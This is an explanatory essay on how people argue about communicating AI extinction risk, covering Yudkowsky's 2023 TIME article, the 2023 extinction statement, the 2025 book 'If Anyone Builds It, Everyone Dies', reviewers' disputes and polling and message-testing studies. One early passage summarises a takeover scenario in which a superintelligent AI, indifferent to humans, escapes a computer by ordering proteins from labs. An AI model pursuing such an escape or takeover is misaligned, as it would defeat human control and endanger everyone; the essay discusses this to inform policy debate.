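# Extinction warnings or measured messages: the dispute over how to talk about AI risk

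## The 2023 TIME article, the 2025 book and what is in dispute

People who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to say so in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, its president, say plainly that such AI will probably kill everyone. Others, many of whom share the worry, think such warnings drive away the voters and officials whose help they need. They would rather state the risk together with its uncertainties, or begin with harms people already feel.

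In a plain extinction message, the speaker tells the public, without softening, that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In a calibrated message, the speaker makes clear their own uncertainty and the range of expert opinion. A concrete-harm message starts with present or near-term harms, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is a half-joking borrowing from probability notation. These estimates are judgements, not measurements, and in the online arguments of 2023 they ranged from about 1 to 99 per cent. The Overton window is the range of policies that someone can propose in public without seeming absurd. Much of the dispute is over whether an extreme proposal widens that range or falls outside it.

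Persuasion can also succeed in one respect and fail in another. Concern is worry about a problem. Salience is how highly people rank it among important problems. Mobilisation means getting people to act, such as by signing a petition, writing to a representative, voting or protesting. A voter can tell a pollster that AI frightens her, rank it well below rents and hospitals, and never do anything about it. People who disagree about whether warnings "work" can't settle the question until they say which of these they mean.

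### What Yudkowsky asked for

The dispute took its present shape in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the companies refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter raises concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace people. It does not use the word "extinction", and it ends with the hope of a long "AI summer". When the letter reached the press on 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder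 Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In an article TIME published the same day, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but he thought they were understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it". He was worried about AI that surpasses human intelligence, rather than AI that competes with it. If anyone builds such a system under anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He said he did not mean a remote chance, but he gave no percentage. He thought people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but only with scientific understanding that might easily take thirty years to reach.

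The reasoning is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human beings. A system that did not care would use the matter around it, including human bodies, for its own purposes, and people would lose any contest with it. It would start out inside a computer, but it might gain a foothold in the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Engineers would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

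He then called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He would have liked to exempt systems that work only on biology, but was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

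Within a day people were accusing him of advocating violence. He replied on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, and the copy of the TIME article on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, includes both replies. Citing George Orwell and Robert Heinlein, he argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that a writer who proposes a treaty should be honest about the possible consequences of enforcing it. He distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful force by individuals, saying that he thinks restrictive zoning laws are wrong but does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. He also wrote that he supports the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons. He wanted governments to accept the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre.

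So he called for a treaty and for conventional military force against data centres that break the ban, even in countries that never signed. He also called for a readiness to face nuclear retaliation. He did not call for private violence, a nuclear first strike, or an attack on any data centre that existed at the time. Judging by the text, the charge that he wanted nuclear strikes is false.

The proposal was still extraordinary, as Yudkowsky himself said, because most arms agreements bind only the countries that sign them. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. When an EA Forum commenter cited that strike and Israel's 2007 attack in Syria, a user named Jason answered that in both cases a nuclear power had hit a country without nuclear weapons, so neither was a good guide to bombing a country that has them. Yudkowsky also claimed that any ordinary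 reader would see what he meant unless someone had misled them first. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, otherwise defended him but doubted this claim, because some regulars there had probably formed the wrong impression on their own.

### The first reactions

Within days, people on the two forums raised the objections that critics still make. One EA Forum commenter expected that the article would fail to bring about a ban, would lose the field its credibility with people who cared about safety but still wanted AI to improve the world, and would "just alienate people". The article did alienate one AI developer in the same discussion, who resented its picture of engineers pressing on with work they believed would kill everyone. He wrote that he and his colleagues did the work because they thought it would benefit humanity.

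Wil Perkins went furthest, predicting that this kind of messaging would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or on people who work in AI, which would discredit AI safety as a cause. Another user called the prediction overconfident and argued that fear of what a few people might do should not stop a serious public discussion. The question of whether such messaging could lead to violence came up again in 2026, after the attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

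A commenter who mostly favoured raising the alarm had a different worry, about the "boy who cried wolf". If AI kept advancing for a few years and nothing terrible happened, people would decide that the doomsayers had overreacted, and the next warning would be harder to give. A podcast interviewer raised much the same point with Yudkowsky the day after the article came out. He answered that nobody was calling existing systems dangerous, and that even GPT-5 would probably not destroy the world. He saw little sense in waiting for a better political moment, because by then companies might have built the technology into everything. He added that he had long assumed a halt had no popular support, until friends told him that people outside the industry were open to one. This is a fair defence of what he wrote, but a weaker answer to the commenter's worry about what the public would remember of it.

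Almost everyone in these threads was guessing about readers unlike themselves, but the user lilly sent the article to four friends and asked what they thought. None of the four worked on AI, was involved in effective altruism or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. She then checked her summary of their views with them.

- One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts believed it possible, and favoured slowing development drastically.
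- Another thought it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving is dangerous, and wanted safeguards. This friend also found the article overwrought, with links missing from the argument, and likened it to Descartes' attempt to prove God's existence by pure logic.
- A third found it hard to argue with, compared disagreeing with Yudkowsky to an anti-vaccine activist disputing with virologists, and thought the case for slowing down obvious.
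- The last found the tone a little over the top and stayed optimistic about AI, while suspecting that this might be a bias, and agreed that there should be more safeguards.

None of the forum user's four friends dismissed the danger, but two disliked how Yudkowsky put it, and all of them wanted much less than he was asking for. They agreed with him partly because they assumed that he knew the subject and that other experts shared his fear. A reader who learned how much experts disagree might have been harder to persuade. The forum user cautioned that her friends were not a representative sample, but their reactions are worth keeping in mind when reading larger studies.

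The response on LessWrong was more favorable. One commenter, who still meant to sign the pause letter, had noticed the Overton window moving for several weeks and hoped the article would make later steps easier. Others expected the message would not persuade a wider audience.

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the TIME article at a White House press briefing (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…*). He first asked about the pause letter, which made a milder request. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" then under way. Doocy then quoted the article's line about everyone on Earth dying and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing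 by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), marks laughter from the room and from Jean-Pierre only at this second question. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre cited the comprehensive process again.

### The one-sentence statement and the book

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a different kind of warning. It was a single sentence that said "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did.

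The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that carries the sentence, explains that people found the most severe risks hard to voice and that the organisers wanted to make this easier. They also wanted worried experts to know how many others were worried. Their LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the aim in terms of the Overton window. The sentence names extinction but gives no probability, date or policy. As one forum commenter remarked, leaving these out is how an organiser gets such a list of signatories, since every further claim gives somebody a reason not to sign.

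Yudkowsky and Soares both signed it too. In September 2025 they set out their own case for general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Companies train modern AI systems rather than design them part by part. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently smart systems will develop goals of their own that bring them into conflict with people, and that people would lose badly. As the "anyone" in the title implies, they think it would make no difference which company or country built such a system first. Their remedy is essentially the one from 2023, a worldwide halt that governments agree on and enforce. A few months before the book came out, Soares had argued that people who hold such views should state them with courage. Several reviewers of the book complained about how certain he and Yudkowsky were.

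Little, Brown and Company published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September, and it sold well. LessWrong users reported in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* that it ranked seventh among combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth among hardcovers. One of them reasonably asked what that meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had, since a list position gives a rank for one week and not the number of copies sold. According to the publisher's description on the book's Apple Books page, The New Yorker and The Guardian were among the outlets that chose it as a book of the year. Yudkowsky and Soares's website lists coverage by CNN, the BBC, The Atlantic and the right-wing programme War Room. Former security officials also endorsed the book. It plainly succeeded in getting attention for a small research institute, but the sales and coverage don't show whether it raised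 the salience of the issue or moved anyone to act.

### Four disagreements in one

The message of the article and the book combines at least four choices, any of which may put a reader off. People who argue about either work tend to treat the message as a single thing to be for or against.

One choice is which harm to lead with. Yudkowsky leads with everyone dying, while the pause letter puts propaganda and jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control. Somebody with a very high P(doom) could still open with lost jobs, reasoning that listeners already understand them, but would then have to decide when to mention the rest.

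Hedging the probability of extinction and talking about nearer harms instead are different remedies, though critics of plain extinction messages often recommend both at once. The difference is clear in the one-sentence statement, whose signers put extinction first but said nothing about how likely it is.

How drastic a policy people support is also less closely tied to their estimate of the risk than it may seem. On the EA Forum, one user called the willingness to bomb data centres in nuclear-armed states "insane" for anyone whose P(doom) is below 20 per cent. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that even a 15 per cent risk should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. A LessWrong commenter who put the risk near 5 per cent thought a 50 per cent risk would call for much the same policy. Another, at about 1 per cent, would have accepted tight restrictions only in return for far more funding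 for research on extending life and raising human intelligence. Some people also support drastic policies without predicting doom. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, since signed by more than 134,000 people, that does not predict that everyone will die but calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

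The TIME article persuaded lilly's friends that somebody should slow AI down, offended a developer, encouraged readers on LessWrong and got a laugh in the White House briefing room. The phrase "the public and policymakers", common in this argument, covers people who listen for different things: a voter with no settled view, an engineer whose work is under attack and an official who has to defend a bill in committee. A warning that wins one of them over may lose another.

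## The case for plain extinction warnings and the case against

### Saying it plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a LessWrong post published in June, before the book came out, Soares accused many people who share his worries of cowardice. He wrote that they fear superintelligence will kill everyone, but when they meet an official they raise a smaller danger, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because they expect it to be better received.

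In the comments, he gave examples of courageous and cowardly statements. The courageous ones include saying that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity shouldn't be running it, or telling a listener that AI is "your most likely cause of death". He thinks even an AI developer can speak courageously, by saying that every AI company ought to shut down but that they are building the technology anyway because they expect to do it better than the next person. His cowardly examples include saying that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, or that the danger deserves attention even if the chance is very small, because the consequences would be so huge. He also includes the statement that companies should manage the "tail risks" they create in unlikely but extreme cases.

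These sentences are cowardly only if the speaker believes the danger is substantial, so a researcher who honestly puts the risk at 1 per cent can fairly talk about small chances. Soares wants people to name what they think is the real problem, but says they can do it politely. They can tell a senator, for example, that he needn't agree, and offer to work with him on other things in the meantime. Soares accepts that arrogance and apparent overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash.

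Soares expects the smaller topics to fail, and gives his reasons in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* on the book's website. He says that arguments a speaker regards as secondary tend to come out slightly wrong, for the same reasons that make them secondary. Listeners notice, conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and trust the speaker less. In the LessWrong discussion, he added that officials who have heard only about bioweapons this year may lose patience with a visitor who returns next year to say that everyone is going to die.

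One objection is that many people in Washington do care about bioweapons. Soares bets that these people would not make bioweapons their first priority if everyone already thought the AI race was suicidal. That is a guess about their motives, and it may be right about some of them, but it does not justify calling people evasive when they worry about both bioweapons and the AI race.

He also doubts that people accept the smaller worries more readily. At one dinner, he says, an elected official voiced a greater fear of superintelligence than the guests had dared to. The response to advance copies of the book also surprised him. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time.

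Soares himself reports the gaps in this evidence. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public. A LessWrong moderator who chose to feature the post found its argument only moderately convincing, because much depended on how the team had gathered the endorsements. Someone on the book's side replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if they were the best of many, since most authors can't get any like them. That may be true, but recommending a book commits a person to little. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, gave the qualified statement. He called himself sceptical that AI's current course leads to extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration, and he might have said the same in response to a calibrated message.

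Even if the smaller topics win support, rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism look quite different from rules to stop superintelligence, and Soares thinks it extremely unlikely that governments will deal with superintelligence by accident while aiming at something else. He had wanted SB 1047, a California bill, to mention extinction explicitly. In his view, the bill left people with the idea that annual safety reports would more or less solve the problem. One LessWrong commenter replied that what a bill does matters far more than what it is about, and that politicians know of many laws whose full effects the sponsors failed to foresee or denied. This is a fair point about a bill that restrains AI companies for some other stated reason, but it is hard to see how a law on deepfakes would halt a training run.

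The psychologist Geoffrey Miller took the advice further than Soares wanted. He argued in the comments that people who really think AI companies are risking everyone's children should call the staff evil, because the public will otherwise conclude that they don't mean it. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that the tactic would not work on him and that radicals often set back their own causes. Others agreed with Miller about the harm but thought "evil" was inaccurate for most of the people causing it. Appealing to honesty does little to settle the dispute, since Miller considers it cowardly to avoid the word and his critics consider the word false.

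In 2026, an EA Forum commenter complained that the book's own allies had wasted the attention it had drawn. People noticed its title, the commenter wrote, but then the AI safety community smothered it with precision, explaining that matters weren't so simple and that many scenarios turned out fine. The commenter had received nine emails about AI safety that week, averaging 2,699 words each. The commenter wanted everyone to start by saying together that we will probably all die, and to hedge only once the public is engaged.

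The commenter offers no evidence that hedging had this effect, and there are other possible causes. Transformer's *Book Review*, for example, said the book should have been a wake-up call but was a chore to read. The two-stage plan also conflicts with Soares's. He asks people to say what they believe, while the commenter wants people who doubt the thesis to repeat it anyway and correct the record later. Soares thinks listeners are good at spotting that kind of pretense.

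### Leaving the uncertainty in

Some people who replied to Soares on LessWrong took his advice about shame without accepting the book's thesis. One commenter did not believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, but could say without embarrassment that there is a realistic way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe and that society should be doing more about it. This ought to count as courage by Soares's own test, which is whether speakers have conveyed the situation and "its direness as you perceive it".

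Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the advice to treat the danger as obvious. He wrote that when a speaker acts as if a contested claim were obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they no longer feel free to ask why anyone would believe the claim. He admitted that one of his own talks had failed in this way. He prefers to state his concerns plainly while marking which are easier to accept, such as "AI is a huge deal" compared with "the AI might want to take our stuff".

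Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to feign certainty. He was criticising insiders who argue about whether the risk is 25 per cent or over 90, but convey only that they aren't sure when an official asks how bad things look. He thought they should start with what both sides accept, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this was why people hedged.

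One commenter still could not honestly follow the advice. They argued that, for someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent, a movement to stop AI makes things much worse in many possible futures, so "this should stop" is not safe to say without saying how. They compared saying it to Iranian leftists saying, correctly, that the Shah's regime should end. Another user replied that people with these scruples often end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would stop if they could. The first commenter admitted to having made that mistake and now tries to say more consistently that of course they wish people wouldn't do this.

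The book's reviewers argued over the same question at greater length. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, called the book disappointing in a review on X. Bensinger answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill explained his position in the comments. He considers the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", giving 1 to 40 per cent as an illustrative range, and his own estimate is near the bottom of it. Given those odds, he would pursue many partial technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage.

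MacAskill worries that the book will draw people away from these easier gains, or push them into bad trade-offs, such as putting all AI development in a few hands. He also worries that people may give up, since a worldwide ban lasting decades looks impossible. He had tried to interest someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. They took the risk very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and found that idea annoyingly dumb. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was largely responsible. Even so, he was agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign did more good than harm, and he didn't think the danger of defeatism was a reason to mislead people.

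Bensinger argued that even a 10 per cent risk is intolerable, because nobody would let their family board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill and Shlegeris pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a different claim, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and said critics may fairly respond to that claim. Shlegeris granted that much weaker claims matter most for decisions. If he is right, much of the case for action doesn't need the strongest claim, and leading with it gives sympathetic readers something to reject.

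The same exchange shows that a calibrated message can mistakenly reassure even a specialist, so it could mislead ordinary readers too. MacAskill had written in his review that the risk of takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger, a specialist at MIRI, nevertheless came away thinking that MacAskill was broadly content with how things were going. He explained later that the phrase could have been a polite way to describe a risk of 1 in 10,000. Shlegeris found this misreading bizarre. MacAskill was happy to add that the situation was "f-ing crazy", and he had some sympathy with the complaint that his tone had not matched the danger, since many readers didn't know his wider views.

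Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, also worries about superintelligence. But in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she argues that drawing attention to AI risk isn't always good, because different accounts of the danger call for different policies. If AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, people get one chance to control it and can learn little from today's systems. If it improves continuously, even quite fast, they get several chances. The book's proposals include a ban on owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thinks these proposals make sense only if the leap is sudden, and she found almost no defence of that assumption in the book. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on it, but she was not persuaded. *Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees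 with her that details matter but prefers reviewers who argued over them without losing track of the big picture.

Some reviewers differed from Yudkowsky and Soares by only a word or two. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, says in his *Book Review* that he would add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title and otherwise agrees. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often limit their claim to AI built with techniques like today's, but sometimes drop that limit. Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, thinks the title is probably true and sees nothing improper in Yudkowsky and Soares being surer of it. Collier notes that Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, another prominent blogger, both recommended the book to general readers despite being much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. Even with both qualifiers, the title would still be a stark warning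 that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will probably die.

Other calibrated arguments rest on much smaller probabilities. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, we will develop a technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. A commenter on Soares's post warned that such arguments remind people of Pascal's mugging, philosophers' term for a demand that relies on an enormous but very improbable stake. People hear such demands regularly and learn to ignore them. Soares agreed that the argument from small chances does a lot of damage, at least when people who think the chance is higher fall back on it.

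### Starting from harms people already feel

In 2026 a technology founder who was new to AI safety argued on LessWrong and the EA Forum that campaigners who want to mobilise the public should not open with extinction. The founder takes the risk seriously and accepts that talking about it has won over British parliamentarians. But the founder argues that AI companies lobby governments before a law is drafted, during drafting and after it passes, while the public gets involved only occasionally. On this view, money decides disputes that get little public attention, only voters can win those that get a lot, and safeguards will last if politicians lose votes for weakening them.

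The founder thinks fear of extinction cannot create that pressure, and cites a British trial in which extinction was the least effective of the AI harms tested at making people willing to act. The post gives three psychological explanations. People push away thoughts of their own death. They expect change to be gradual, so they discount stories in which AI escapes control within months. And if everyone dies, the story has nobody to rescue and no role for the listener.

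The founder's model is the campaign that followed the 2017 death of Molly Russell, a British fourteen-year-old who had viewed a lot of material about self-harm online. Her father spoke publicly about what Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. The founder says people had treated such cases as a matter of personal discipline, but then began to ask who designs these platforms and what they gain from it.

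The Online Safety Act of 2023 went well beyond the original complaint. It requires platforms to moderate content and check ages, and it lets ministers and the regulator, Ofcom, extend the rules without a new Act. The government has since applied it to AI chatbots, after people used Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, to make fake intimate images. Many people dislike the law. Users get round the age checks, and more than half a million people signed a petition for repeal. Parliament debated repeal and refused. The founder attributes this to cross-party support for child safety.

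The coroner's September 2022 finding can't have started the bill, which was already before Parliament. A bigger difficulty is that the Act grew from covering some online content to covering more of it, whereas a law on chatbots and children would have to extend to how companies train their models to do anything about superintelligence. The founder answers that both problems need some of the same measures, such as testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, though the post calls this its least proven claim.

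Soares would say that none of these measures stops anyone from building superintelligence, since a company can report its incidents and keep building. The founder replies that safer products for children are worth having even if nothing larger follows. That is true, but it won't reassure someone who expects AI to kill those children.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has tried something similar. A campaigner who had spent about a year there described the results in a comment under Soares's post. The group had hoped that people would join for any reason and come to fear extinction later, as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but got no response. Campaigns about copyright attracted little attention.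 The campaigner now wants all of PauseAI's messages to lead with extinction. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken promises made at an AI summit in Seoul, it gave extinction as a major reason to care, both on its placards and in its speeches.

This is one group's experience, which the campaigner could not explain, and it isn't quite what the founder proposes. Artists who want to be paid for their work had little reason to join a group founded for another purpose, but they might have responded to a campaign that offered them a remedy. One reader of the founder's post thinks the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong and would never join a movement devoted to them, but would join one about harms already visible. Supporters like this would make the movement larger, but they might well leave when it asked for a halt.

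### What the disagreement turns on

Whether plain extinction warnings are wise depends largely on how likely catastrophe is if governments take only moderate steps. If the risk is 10 per cent and a set of modest measures would halve it, a warning that distracts people from those measures does a lot of harm. One EA Forum user who replied to MacAskill doubted that such measures would bring the risk below even 50 per cent, and anyone who believes that has little to lose by annoying moderates.

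Time matters as much. The Online Safety Act came six years after Molly Russell's death. In 2025 Soares noted that the heads of AI companies were talking of AI that outperforms human researchers within one to four years, and he argued that there was probably no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. But treaties are slow too, and a short deadline favours plain warnings only if they can bring about a worldwide halt sooner than other messages can achieve something useful.

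The argument about honesty is mostly about which topics to raise, since hardly anyone in the dispute recommends saying things one doesn't believe. Soares thinks a speaker can mislead while saying only true things, by hiding their reason for being involved. A campaigner who takes up child safety purely as a way to get superintelligence banned is hiding that reason, and parents may feel used when they find out, whereas one who cares about child safety for its own sake hides nothing.

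The concrete-harm strategy can reduce the risk of extinction only if people who worry about one harm also come to worry about others. The founder imagines a parent who first worries about a child's AI companion, learns that developers can't make such systems reliably safe, and begins to wonder about more powerful ones. PauseAI's experience with the artists suggests that people may stay focused on the problem they came for. Researchers can't test the odds of catastrophe now, but they can test whether concern spreads by showing people a message about one harm and measuring how they feel about the others.

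## What polls and message tests show about the public

### Whether warnings change what people believe

Critics of extinction warnings often say they distract people from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the largest experimental study of how worries about AI affect each other. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

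That answers the complaint for individual readers, but it is harder for a legislature to pass two bills than for a voter to worry about two problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that extinction stories might still draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

Longer texts can also change opinions, at least for an hour. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether descriptions that make AI sound human affect what people think of it, and found little effect. To check that one reading session could change anyone's views at all, the team also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and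 less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about humans losing control of AI were inconclusive.

The team calculated that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if readers' views had shifted than if they had not. This number, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, not the size of the shift. The before-and-after test had no comparison group, and the packet mixed extinction with other harms, so nobody can tell which of them changed readers' views. The researchers also paid each participant $16.50 and dropped anyone who failed a comprehension test, so these readers were more attentive than most campaigns can expect.

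Soares tested his message on the audience at a talk he gave about the book at Harvard in March 2026, and the results appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated and put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

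The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. That overstates the change, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The movement came mostly from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

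People who attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already about 50 per cent, while AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and Soares was one of its authors. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, so the results omit anyone who left in annoyance. Still, if a plain extinction message generally put newcomers off, at least a few of the 15 would probably have lowered their estimates.

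Whether a story has a victim may matter more to readers than whether it is true. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI harm, such as biased facial recognition or deepfakes. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern. The most compelling one, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. This weakens the idea that only present harms can be compelling, though a story about one person's death is very different from a warning about human extinction.

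Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot in which 79 per cent of participants reported more concern after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. The figure is weak evidence because participants were judging their own change of mind just after reading something meant to cause it.

### Which messages people prefer

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025 to find out which one a campaigner should use if they can afford only one advertisement. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI.

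The team used best-worst scaling, which pollsters call MaxDiff. Respondents saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons within a set. For example, if someone sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least, the only unknown is how they would rank children against weapons.

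The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. The invented figures below show this calculation for 100 people who each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
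| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

These scores would be the same if all four messages made people want to sign a petition or if none did. Forcing people to choose avoids a weakness of ordinary rating scales, which let people call everything important. But the ranking cannot show whether any message changes minds, because nobody measured respondents' views before and after they read the messages.

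In the test, messages about jobs performed best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

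They also found that a single sentence could lower a theme's average. One message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it pulled the mental health average below zero, when it would otherwise have been zero. A theme with only three messages is vulnerable to this, and a different writer's extinction messages might have scored better or worse.

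The team wanted to find messages that would make people act, but people do not always know what will move them. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a campaign that Shreedhar designed and evaluated with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to LSE's *how climate movements can use social media*, people told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. In a trial on 350,000 people on social media, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did images of floods close to home. Responding to an advertisement is a small commitment, and the trial compared ways of talking about one danger rather than different dangers. Still, the result is a good reason not to use a preference test to predict behaviour.

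Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on terror management theory to explain why people resist talk of extinction. According to this theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs. The team infers that most people will dismiss a message like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than this suggests. *Many Labs 4* (2022), by Richard Klein and colleagues, repeated one of its classic experiments at 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory dispute how the study handled its samples. Research on frightening messages also offers the theory little support. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from more than 27,000 people and found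 that such messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and no circumstances in which they backfired.

In studies, frightening messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. Much of this research was about health, where a frightened person can stop smoking or get a test. People can do much less about superintelligence, which seems a better reason to doubt that extinction warnings work on their own than any general aversion to thinking about death.

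Some of the team's own evidence also fits the theory badly. People in its focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, and messages about children did very well. In a footnote, the team accepts that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, and explains that viewers could relate it to Hiroshima and other cities bombed in the Second World War. That supports another of the team's explanations, that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives, and leaves little for fear of death to explain.

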